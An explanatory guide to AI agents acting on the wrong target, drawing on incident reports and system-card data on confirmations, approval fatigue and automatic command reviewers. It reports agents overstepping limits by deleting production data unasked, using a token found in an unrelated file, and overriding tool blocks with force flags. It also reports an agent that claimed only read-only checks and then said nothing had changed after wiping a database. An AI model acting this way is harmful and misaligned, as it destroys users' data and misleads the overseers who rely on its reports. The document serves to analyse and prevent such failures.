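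The choices in a question can also mislead. If the user means a John who isn't in the address book, asking "John Marsh or John Abara?" encourages them to pick the closer of two wrong answers. Adding "or someone else?" lets them say that the search missed the right person.

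## Checking which branch, directory or database a command will reach

An agent can ask the user about an ambiguity only if it notices one, and many commands don't look ambiguous because they don't name the branch, directory or database they act on. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a website's build folder. The agent runs `rm -rf build`, which deletes the "build" folder in the agent's current directory. If that directory belongs to another project, the agent deletes the wrong folder, even though the same command would have been correct in the website's directory.

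The target in this case is implicit and comes from the environment, meaning the settings in force when the command runs. The table gives an example for each of five common sources.

| Command | What selects the target | How to check it first |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf build` | The current directory | `pwd` |
| `git push --force` | The checked-out branch and the server branch linked to it | `git branch -vv` |
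| `prisma db push` | An environment variable, often `DATABASE_URL` | Print the database's host and name |
| `aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier main` | The cloud profile, which determines the account | `aws sts get-caller-identity` |
| `gh repo delete notes` | The stored login, which determines whose "notes" it is | `gh auth status` |

The AWS command does name a database, but two cloud accounts can each contain one called "main". An agent looking for "main" will find a single match because it searches only the account it is logged in to.

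Agents usually inherit these settings from the user. Docker explains that a coding agent runs commands through the user's own shell (the program that interprets typed commands) and with all of the user's permissions. Before running a command, the shell replaces `~` with the path of the user's home directory, and a variable such as `$FOLDER` with its current value. If the variable is empty, `rm -rf "$FOLDER"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete every file on the machine. Claude Code's auto mode now asks before it runs `rm -rf` with an unresolved variable, according to Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026).

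### How a migration reaches production

Suppose a developer has a test database on a laptop and a production database that customers use, and asks an agent to add a phone number to each customer's record.

1. The agent edits the schema file, which describes the tables the program expects.
2. It runs `prisma db push`. Prisma is a tool for managing databases, and this command changes a database to match the schema file.
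3. The command contains no address, so Prisma reads one from `DATABASE_URL` in a file called `.env`.
4. The developer put the production address there last week to investigate a bug and forgot to change it back.
5. Prisma connects to production, finds data that doesn't fit the schema file, and stops with a warning that the change would destroy it.
6. The agent runs the command again with the flag `--accept-data-loss`, which would be reasonable on a test database.

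The example above is invented, but Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a case in which a request about one schema field ended with 87 dropped tables because the `.env` file pointed at production. Madden works for Prisma and is promoting its new version, though his explanation also reflects badly on the older versions. When a database tool blocks a command, its error message often includes the flag that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it.

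The warning in step 5 was also a clue. If a database that should hold a few made-up customers contains thousands of real ones, the agent is probably connected to the wrong database.

### Production as the shadow database

Some Prisma commands also use a second, disposable database called a shadow database. To plan a migration, older versions replay all the earlier migrations in it. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually creates this database automatically, but many hosting services don't allow that, so the developer has to supply the address of one. If the developer supplies the production address by mistake, Prisma will wipe the production database.

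Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an incident at the company, which makes blogging software. A coding agent was working in a temporary directory where somebody had left a `.env` file with production credentials after an earlier debugging session. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave it the production address as both the database to inspect and the shadow database. Prisma wiped and rebuilt the live database. The agent had written just before running the command that it would make only read-only checks, and it reported just afterward that production was healthy and that it had changed nothing.

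The variable that held the address was called `PROD`, so the agent probably knew it was inspecting production, but it was wrong about which database the command would wipe. This was still a wrong-target action, because the same command would have done no harm if the shadow field had held a disposable database's address. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* points out that the word "diff" suggests a comparison that changes nothing.

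People make the same mistake. azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, describes typing the production address into the shadow database field and losing every table. yura250292 (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, reports that in May of that year another company's database was wiped the same way.

In a better-known case from late July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal web project within ten minutes. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix structural problems. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database as the shadow database, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. The losses included users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software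 tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the project's old migration files didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

Antipov reports that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. But the agent could also have run the same command if it knew the database was live and didn't realise that Prisma wipes a shadow database. This second explanation fits the log in Wisp's case, and it is at least as likely here, since the developer had given the agent the live database to work on. A reminder that "this is production" would help an agent that thought it was in a test environment, but not one that thought its command was harmless.

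### Old branches, my job and 29 worktrees

In other incidents, the user's request was ambiguous about the target, and the agent chose one without checking. In one incident from Anthropic's log, the agent deleted "old branches" from the shared server. In another, it tried to cancel "my job" by deleting the job with the closest name.

Both agents had searched too broadly for candidates. In Git, `git branch` lists local branches and `git branch -r` lists the server's. Starting with the local list would have been safer, because a developer can usually download a deleted local branch again if the server still has it. The request about the job included the word "my", and shared clusters normally record who submitted each job, so the agent could have searched only the user's own jobs before comparing names.

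*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes a similar mistake in more detail. A worktree is an extra working folder attached to a repository, which lets a developer keep several branches open at once. Gaubert asked Claude Code to remove one broken worktree, identified by its path, and it did. The agent then mentioned that he had about 30 worktrees and offered to remove the ones he no longer needed. Gaubert replied, "Yeah go ahead."

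Gaubert expected the agent to work out which worktrees were out of date and perhaps show him a list. Instead it ran a loop that removed every folder matching `.claude/worktrees/*/`. The asterisk matches any name, so the names of the 29 worktrees the agent deleted didn't appear in the command. The branches and their commits survived, but he lost all his uncommitted work.

Gaubert partly blames himself and says that the agent took his words literally. That seems too generous to the agent, which had offered to remove the worktrees he didn't need. Even a literal reading of that offer requires finding out which ones they were.

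Git's default behavior would also have prevented most of the damage, because git won't remove a worktree with uncommitted changes unless the command includes `--force`. The agent had needed that flag for the broken worktree and then kept it in the loop. Without it, git would have removed only the clean worktrees.

### A swapped list and a folder of links

An implicit target can also change while the agent is working. Terraform, a tool for creating and deleting cloud infrastructure, keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. The command `terraform destroy` deletes every resource on that list, though the command itself doesn't name any of them.

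*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes what this can lead to. In February 2026 Grigorev, who runs a site of data courses, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He had changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

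While the agent was working on removing the duplicates, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system behind his courses. It then said that `terraform destroy` would be a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev hadn't noticed the swap and thought this sounded sensible, so he let it go ahead. The command deleted the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later.

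Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake led to the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates if the agent hadn't swapped the state files. Grigorev also made the outcome worse by putting both websites into one Terraform setup, against the agent's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* adds that he was using a mode that skips permission requests.

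File links can redirect a command in a similar way. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of a project without touching the live files, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere. The agent ran its cleanup on the right directory, but the cleanup followed the junctions back to the live files and deleted 48,218 of them, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. The article is based on a Reddit post that has since been deleted, so the numbers are hard to check.

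Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, describes a borderline case. He had asked Claude to build a sandbox, a protected area where agents could create temporary files. He writes that the agent tested it by running `rm -rf` on his home directory, and that the sandbox didn't work. Presumably the agent expected the sandbox to protect the real files. It could have tested this by trying to delete one worthless file.

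### The PocketOS deletion

The most widely reported case involved a wrong target and two other failures. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in about nine seconds. PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies and hosted the database on Railway, a cloud hosting company.

The fullest account comes from the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage attached to a service. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a request to delete a volume, identified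 by a long ID, and Railway immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database.

Three things had gone wrong, and correcting any one of them would have saved the production data:

- Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. If it had reported the mismatch and waited, no volume would have been lost.
- The ID belonged to a production volume. With a staging volume's ID, the deletion would still have been unauthorized, but the rental companies would have kept their reservations.
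- The token worked for production. If it had been valid only for staging, Railway would have refused the request.

Only the second is a wrong-target error. An ID beginning "3d2c42fb" identifies one volume but doesn't show which environment the volume belongs to. Neither Crane nor Railway explains where the agent got the ID.

Crane and Railway agree that the agent was not instructed to delete anything. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also describes the deletion as the agent's own attempt to fix something unrelated. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. That conflicts with Crane's description of the task, although the token did give the agent access to live infrastructure.

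Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which could be restricted to one environment, and that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice clear. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains, and none of the token types Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete a production volume.

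Early reports also got the recovery wrong, because they relied on Crane's first post. At that point PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup, and Railway couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer. Jacobs described the later data as permanently lost, and Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover it. But Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the next day that Railway had restored the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said Railway did so within 30 minutes of the two of them getting in touch. Railway had kept separate disaster backups that PocketOS couldn't see.

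A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API the agent used deleted it at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

### What a confession is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether environments shared the volume ID. Crane presents this reply as a written confession, and many news reports repeated it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be cautious about details that came from the chatbot.

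That advice is sound, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes an explanation that fits the conversation so far. Here, the conversation included the deletion, the rules the agent had broken and an upset user. The explanation may be true, and a guess about staging would account for the deletion well. But it is weak evidence, because the model would probably have written something similar whatever had led to the command. The reply also raises the possibility that staging and production shared a volume, which neither company has confirmed.

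Wisp recommends reading the session log instead of questioning the agent afterwards. In its own case, the agent's first summary wrongly reported that nothing had changed, while the log recorded the exact command at 14:32:39. The first new user account appeared in the empty database 72 seconds later. The database's internal records also showed that the tables had recently been recreated, except those managed by a different program, which pointed to Prisma. The agent's note that it intended only read-only checks is better evidence than a later confession because the agent wrote it before the outcome was known, though it is still only text from a model.

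The agent in the Opus 5 case also told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. It was right about the damage, but that doesn't show whether it had mistaken the production database for a test one.

### A checklist before a destructive command

An agent or its developer should take the following steps in order. The judgements about which incidents these steps would have stopped assume that someone acts on the results.

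1. Print the resolved environment. This means the directory, branch, cloud account and database host, without passwords. In the 87-table case, it would have shown the production host. For a Prisma command, the printout should also state which database will be wiped, which would have exposed the mistake at Wisp and in the Opus 5 case.
2. List what the command would affect, after expanding patterns and following links. Gaubert would have seen 29 worktrees, and the user with old branches would have seen that they were on the server. The list for the test copy would have included 48,218 live files.
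3. Use full identifiers that a person can read. A job's number, name and owner together would have shown whether "my job" belonged to the user. At PocketOS, the volume ID was complete but unreadable, so the agent should have looked up the volume's name and environment too.
4. Give each environment its own credentials. A token for staging alone would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and an agent with only test credentials couldn't have wiped Wisp's database or dropped the 87 tables.
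5. Do a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. `terraform plan -destroy` would have listed Grigorev's production database, as long as he ran it after the agent swapped the state files.
6. Require the user to name the specific stack, meaning the set of resources that a tool manages together. Grigorev had asked only for the removal of duplicates, so this rule would have blocked `terraform destroy`.

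Anthropic has since added the last rule to Claude Code, whose auto mode blocks `terraform destroy` and similar commands unless the user asked to destroy the specific stack. It also blocks several git commands that discard work unless the user asked to discard it. The rule about stacks doesn't protect resources that share a stack with the one the user wants to delete. Grigorev had put two websites into one setup, so a request to destroy that setup by name could have deleted both.

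Dry runs have a weakness too, because a command that looks like one can still change the database. `prisma migrate diff` looked like a dry run, but it wiped Wisp's production database. An agent should therefore do its dry runs with credentials that can read the database but not change it, since these would have prevented the wipe.

If a developer can take only one step, separate credentials are the best choice, because the server enforces them even when the agent is wrong about where it is. Most of the other steps depend on someone reading the output, and people who approve commands all day stop reading them closely. But credentials can't help when the right and wrong targets are in the same environment, as with the worktrees and the branches, so the list matters most in those cases.

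Some tools now prompt the agent about its environment. According to the documentation for Prisma 7, an agent that attempts a forced reset has to confirm whether the database is for development or production and get the user's explicit consent. This helps if the agent looks up the answer, but an agent that has mistaken production for development will answer incorrectly and may falsely reassure the user. The check applies to a reset command, but the agents at Wisp and in the Opus 5 case used `migrate diff`.

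In Prisma 8, which has no shadow database, each database stores a marker that records the version of its structure. A migration runs only if the marker matches the version it was planned for. Madden claims that this stops a migration when the `.env` file points to the wrong database, but it does so only if the two databases have different versions. A test database and a production database often have the same structure just before a change, so both markers match. A second marker with the name of the environment would be more reliable, because a database labelled "production" keeps that label no matter which `.env` file points to it.

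## Showing the user the exact target before acting

Separate credentials can keep an agent out of a production database, but they don't stop it from choosing the wrong one of two permitted targets. The user knows which target they meant, so before a serious action the agent should show its choice and ask for approval. This request is a confirmation, whereas a clarification comes earlier, while the agent is still deciding between candidates.

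Suppose the user wants the contract to go to John Marsh and the agent has chosen John Abara. The agent could ask, "Send this to John?" The user did say "John", so they approve. The question repeats the user's words and leaves out how the agent interpreted them, which is the part that went wrong. The user would be much more likely to catch the mistake in this version:

> Email "Supply contract (signed).pdf" to John Abara at Northgate Ltd, j.abara@northgate.example? This goes to 1 person outside your company, not to John Marsh in Finance. You can't recall it.

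### What a confirmation must contain

The longer prompt includes four things that the short one lacks.

1. The resolved identifier, meaning the value the tool will use, such as an email address, a job number or the full path of a folder. It needs a readable name beside it.
2. A detail that separates the target from the nearest alternative. A surname does this for the three Johns. Two reservations for Sophia Silva need a route or a date, and if both flights leave on the same day, the date won't help.
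3. The number of items affected. In Gaubert's case this was 29 worktrees.
4. Whether the user can undo the action. "Delete" can mean moving a file to a bin or destroying it at once. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's website offered an undo and its API didn't.

The nearest alternative is usually the second-best match from the lookup. If the lookup returned only one match, the prompt should show whether the search was complete. If the candidates are other people's records, the prompt should include only details that the user has already given or is entitled to see.

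Even a prompt that shows the full target helps only if the user knows enough to spot a mistake. Showing Mike Waltz the number saved under "Brian Hughes" would probably not have helped, but a note that the phone had added the number automatically might have made him check it.

### Taking the details from the tool call

The model that chose the target often writes the confirmation too. If it selects Marsh as the recipient of an email but copies Abara's address into the call, its summary will name Marsh, and the user will approve an email to Abara. The host can prevent this by holding the finished call, reading the recipient's address from it and looking up that address in the directory. It then shows the user the result and, if they approve, runs the call unchanged.

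OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes copying errors of this sort. Operator was an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots and moving a cursor. When it needed to copy an access key or a Bitcoin wallet address, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and it made mistakes. A summary such as "I'll pay the address you gave me" would hide the error. Software could compare the copied address with the original more reliably than a user could.

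The model that reviews commands in Claude Code works similarly. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results to its input, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. An agent's explanation can also mislead a person. Wisp's agent said it would run nothing but read-only checks just before it wiped the live database.

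Showing the raw call isn't always enough. If an agent writes commands to a file and then runs the file, the call shows only the file's name, so Anthropic tells its reviewer to judge the commands inside. A prompt shown to a user should likewise list the real folders, after the shell has filled in variables and expanded patterns.

When an agent works through a screen, its tool call may contain only the coordinates of a click, and the recipient's name appears only on the page. The host then has to show the user the page, or read the recipient from it, at the moment of the click.

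### Operator's errors and its two sample prompts

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe. Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, put the wrong date on a medication reminder, and ordered the wrong food.

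OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before it finalised purchases, emails and other actions with outside effects. OpenAI estimates that these confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases that called for it. If it asked about its own errors at the same rate, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they were asked about (0.90/0.92) to reach a 90% reduction, which seems optimistic.

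The card includes two sample prompts. In one, the user asked for an email requesting a password reset. Operator replied that it had drafted the email. It named the recipient and purpose and asked whether to send it. In the other, the user asked it to delete all emails under the "GitHub Notifications" label in Gmail. Operator replied that it had selected them all and asked whether to delete them.

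| What the user needs to know | Password reset email | Deleting notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The recipient, as a name or an address | "The GitHub Notifications label" |
| Detail that rules out alternatives | Only if the prompt gave an address | The label's name |
| Number affected | One email | Not given |
| Whether the user can undo it | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI redacted the recipient, so the first prompt may have given a full address or just repeated a name from the request. If it repeated a name, it identified the target no more precisely than "Send this to John?" The second prompt is worse because "all the emails" could mean 12 or 12,000, and a user who expected a dozen would have no reason to stop the agent. Each prompt came with a screenshot, which may have supplied some of the missing details to a user who studied it.

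### How often newer models ask

OpenAI (2025) reported in May that a newer version of Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of cases, including every financial transaction in the test. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, and rescored the two Operator models at 90.8% and 92.1%. A difference of two points can therefore come from a change in the test. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because of limitations in the test.

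OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) introduced a revised test and described a new approach in which the model follows confirmation rules written into its instructions, so developers can make them stricter or looser. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (both 2026) report results in the same three categories. The table gives the share of cases in which each model asked when it should have.

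| Model | Date | Overall (2025) or general (2026) | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| Operator, newer version | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

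Because the test changed, the 2025 and 2026 figures can't be safely compared, but the 2026 figures show no improvement from one model to the next. They also measure only whether the model asked for confirmation. "Send this to John?" could count as a success even though it doesn't specify which John, and a model that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI tracks unnecessary requests for confirmation separately.

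OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring what confirmations achieve. OpenAI gave models tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and similar resources that made mistakes likely. It ran them with and without a policy that told them when to get the user's approval. These are the rates of unwanted outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
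|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate of bad outcomes, mostly through fewer transactions. It had much less effect on messages, the category that would include wrong recipients. Astra avoided most bad outcomes even without the policy, so there was little left to prevent. The categories don't separate wrong targets from actions that nobody requested. OpenAI also made the tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

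### How banks check a payee's name

A confirmation can show the user a bank account number, but most people can't tell whose account it is. Banks deal with this by asking the bank that holds the account. Britain's largest banks introduced their system, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. It works in four steps:

1. The payer enters the payee's name, sort code and account number, and chooses a personal or business account.
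2. The payer's bank sends these details to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank compares the name with the one on the account and returns an answer.
4. The payer sees the answer and decides whether to go ahead.

| Answer | What the payer learns |
|---|---|
| Match | The name belongs to the account |
| Close match | The name is slightly wrong, and the bank shows the correct one |
| No match | The account is in a different name, which the bank doesn't reveal |

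Sometimes the bank can't complete the check, so the payer doesn't learn whether the name matches. The EU's equivalent, Verification of Payee, compares a name with an IBAN, an international account number. Since October 2025, the Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 has required banks in the euro area to offer this check free of charge before the payer authorises the transfer.

The three answers balance accuracy against privacy. Someone who types "Jon Marsh" almost knows the account holder's name, so correcting it reveals little. Someone who types a random name learns only that it's wrong, so they can't use the system to find out who owns an account.

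This check is good at catching mistyped numbers, because the wrong account will rarely belong to someone with the same name. It is less useful when an agent picks the wrong John. If the agent copies both the name and the number from Abara's entry, they belong together and the bank will report a match. The check would help more if the agent took the name from the user's request. If the user asked to pay John Marsh and the agent used the number from Abara's entry, the bank would report no match. If the user only said "John", though, the bank would have too little to compare.

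The same idea could have helped Waltz. If Signal had compared "Brian Hughes" with a verified name for the number's owner, it would have found Goldberg's name instead.

A payer can normally continue after a "no match", and sometimes has good reason to, for example if a plumber's account is in a trading name. An agent should always stop and pass the warning to the user.

### Tying an approval to one target

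EU payment rules in force since September 2019 also limit what an approval covers. When an online payment requires strong authentication, such as a code from a banking app, the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee. The resulting code works only for that amount and payee. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the listed payees.

An agent's host could do the same with any action by recording the tool, target, content and number of items when the user approves, and refusing to run a call that differs. Approval to email the signed contract to Marsh would then not cover sending it to Abara, or sending Marsh the salary file. The rule about batches could also apply to a request like "clean up old branches", with the user approving one complete list instead of each branch separately.

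Without this link, a system can apply an approval to actions the user didn't approve. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the history on the server. In others, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

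### Typing the name before deletion

Some software makes users type a resource's name before they can delete it or shut it down. GitHub does this before it deletes a repository. A Linux program called molly-guard does it when someone connected to a server remotely tries to shut it down or restart it. An administrator with windows open on two servers can easily type the command in the wrong one. When molly-guard prompts for the server's name, the administrator types the name of the server they have in mind, and molly-guard cancels the command if that name doesn't match the server they are connected to.

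Asking the user to type the name works best when they have to recall it. GitHub's page displays the name, so a user can copy it without thinking about whether it's the right repository, though the step still slows them down and shows them the name. molly-guard's question tests which server the administrator believes they're using, although many systems also show the server's name at the start of each command line.

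Railway could have asked PocketOS's founder to type the name of the environment he expected to change. He would presumably have typed "staging", and the server could have compared this with the volume's actual environment and refused. But the person has to answer the prompt himself, because an agent will enter the name of the resource it has already chosen, even if that choice is wrong. Command-line tools often have a flag that skips the prompt, such as `--yes` in GitHub's tool, and an agent shouldn't be able to use it.

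The name also has to be unique, so a user deleting a repository should type its owner as well. In one hospital trial of a related step, clinicians who had to re-enter a patient's details placed fewer orders for the wrong patient. But typing takes longer than clicking, so it suits rare deletions better than everyday email.

### Approval fatigue

All of these prompts work only if someone reads them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it calls the tendency to stop paying attention after many prompts "approval fatigue".

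The 93% approval rate doesn't show how many of those approvals were careless. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and reject 70, which gives the same rate. If exactly 70 commands were harmful and the users rejected all of them, they reviewed perfectly. But if 20 were harmful, the users could have approved all 20 and rejected 70 harmless commands because they preferred a different approach. To measure carelessness, researchers need to know which commands the users should have rejected.

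Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97%, which has the same weakness, but it also reports an experiment that avoids this problem. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

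The testers had none of their own files to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Users might catch even fewer wrong targets, because these can look normal. An email to John Abara doesn't stand out the way a command to wipe a disk does.

If an agent asks for confirmation in 92% of cases and users catch 13.6% of the errors they see, confirmations prevent about 13% of errors (0.92 × 0.136), far below Operator's estimated 90% reduction. The real figure for email may be much higher, depending on how many prompts came before, because someone who approves two emails a day will probably read them more closely than a programmer on the 50th prompt.

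Users also turn prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Running without protection is also risky. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 accidentally wiped some users' home directories in a mode that gave it full access to their machines.

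People approve some kinds of request less readily than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than single commands, because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

Anthropic addresses this by having a second model review most commands. In the experiment, this reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands. Anthropic published these results while announcing the feature as its new default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

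Its data from real sessions is weaker because users choose the approval mode. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. But some users switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate for manual approval even if people reviewed commands well.

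An automatic reviewer also can't decide for the user which John they meant. It can block a command that nobody should run, but it may not catch a contract sent to Abara by mistake, because sending him one could be reasonable on another day. It helps with wrong-target errors mainly by removing routine prompts, which leaves the user more attention for the few that only they can answer.

### When to interrupt

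A confirmation is worthwhile when

q × d × H > C,

where q is the chance that the target is wrong, d is the chance that the user will notice, H is the harm and C is the cost of interrupting. In the earlier example, the salary file had a 5% chance of going to the wrong John and would do £10,000 of harm. If the user catches 17% of errors, the prompt saves £85 on average, and if 50 prompts about lunch invitations have brought this down to 5%, it saves £25. Both are well above the 20p cost of asking, but the lunch prompts have cost the user £60 of protection as well as their time. The detection rates come from programmers, so the amounts are only illustrative.

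This suggests the following rules.

1. Don't ask before reading, drafting or making a change that the user can easily undo. Make the change and report the exact target.
2. Always ask before an action that is serious and hard to reverse, such as a large payment, a sensitive message to an outsider or a deletion in production. Experienced users already draw the line about here. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes engineers who let Claude Code run without approvals but still check messages to other people or changes to production by hand. These are customer stories on Anthropic's own site, but they show where people who dislike prompts choose to keep them.
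3. Ask for clarification if two candidates are still plausible. A confirmation that names only one of them encourages the user to accept a guess.
4. Put known targets in the plan, where users seem more willing to object. Ask again only if the agent later finds a different target or a larger number of items.
5. Ask once about a batch, with the count and the full list, and put unusual items first. For 29 worktrees, those with uncommitted work belong at the top.
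6. Use software to block what no user should approve, and to allow what is clearly harmless. An engineer in Vorwerck's account built a filter that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person.
7. Save typed names for rare deletions that nobody can undo. If users have to type a name ten times a day, they will start copying it without reading.

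## Keeping a reference valid until it is used

A user who approves an email to John Marsh approves the address and the attachment as they are at that moment. If the agent sends the email an hour later, a colleague may have replaced the attachment, making the reference stale even though the agent originally resolved it correctly.

### How a correct identifier goes wrong

| What happens after the lookup | What the agent has stored | What it reaches later |
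|---|---|---|
| A colleague saves over the file | A file path | The same path with different contents |
| A colleague adds work to a branch | The branch's name | A branch with work the agent hasn't seen |
| An administrator deletes a database and creates another with the same name | The database's name | A different database |
| A phone company reassigns a number | The number | A stranger |
| A banner loads and pushes a web page down | The position of a button | Whatever is there now |

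Phone numbers are especially prone to going out of date because the address book doesn't change when they do. Phone companies give disconnected numbers to new customers. If Marsh's old number now belongs to someone else and the user never updated his entry, an agent asked to "text John the door code" will text a stranger. Reading the entry again won't help, and a confirmation showing Marsh's name and number will look right. In the United States, callers can check a national database to see whether a number has been disconnected since a date when they knew who had it. An agent could use the date of Marsh's last reply. That date is useful even without a database, because a number he replied from yesterday is more likely to still be his than one he last replied from three years ago.

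### Four hours of one task

Suppose a user shows an agent a launch document and says, "When the tests pass, delete the old launch branch and send everyone in the sales group the document I just showed you."

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The user makes the request. The document is at version 4. |
| 09:01 | **Resolution:** the agent stores the file's ID, the branch name `launch-old` and the sales group's 12 addresses. |
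| 09:05 | The user approves both actions and goes into a meeting. |
| 10:20 | **Change:** a colleague adds two commits (saved sets of changes) to `launch-old`. |
| 11:00 | **Change:** Priya leaves the sales group and Omar joins it. |
| 11:40 | **Change:** a colleague adds draft prices to the document and saves it as version 5. |
| 13:00 | **Action:** the tests pass. The agent deletes the branch and emails the file. |

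The agent deletes two commits that nobody agreed to delete. The email tool attaches the current version of the file, which contains the draft prices, and sends it to Priya but not to Omar. All the identifiers still work, so no tool reports an error. A check on the number of recipients would also pass, because the group still has 12 members.

### Resolving early and resolving late

The user meant the document as it was at 09:00, but the sales group as it would be when the email went out. The agent should therefore have resolved "the document I just showed you" immediately and kept that version, and resolved "everyone in the sales group" just before sending. Instead, it stored a file ID without a version, so it would use whatever the document contained at 13:00, and it copied out the group's addresses at 09:01, so it would miss any later changes in membership.

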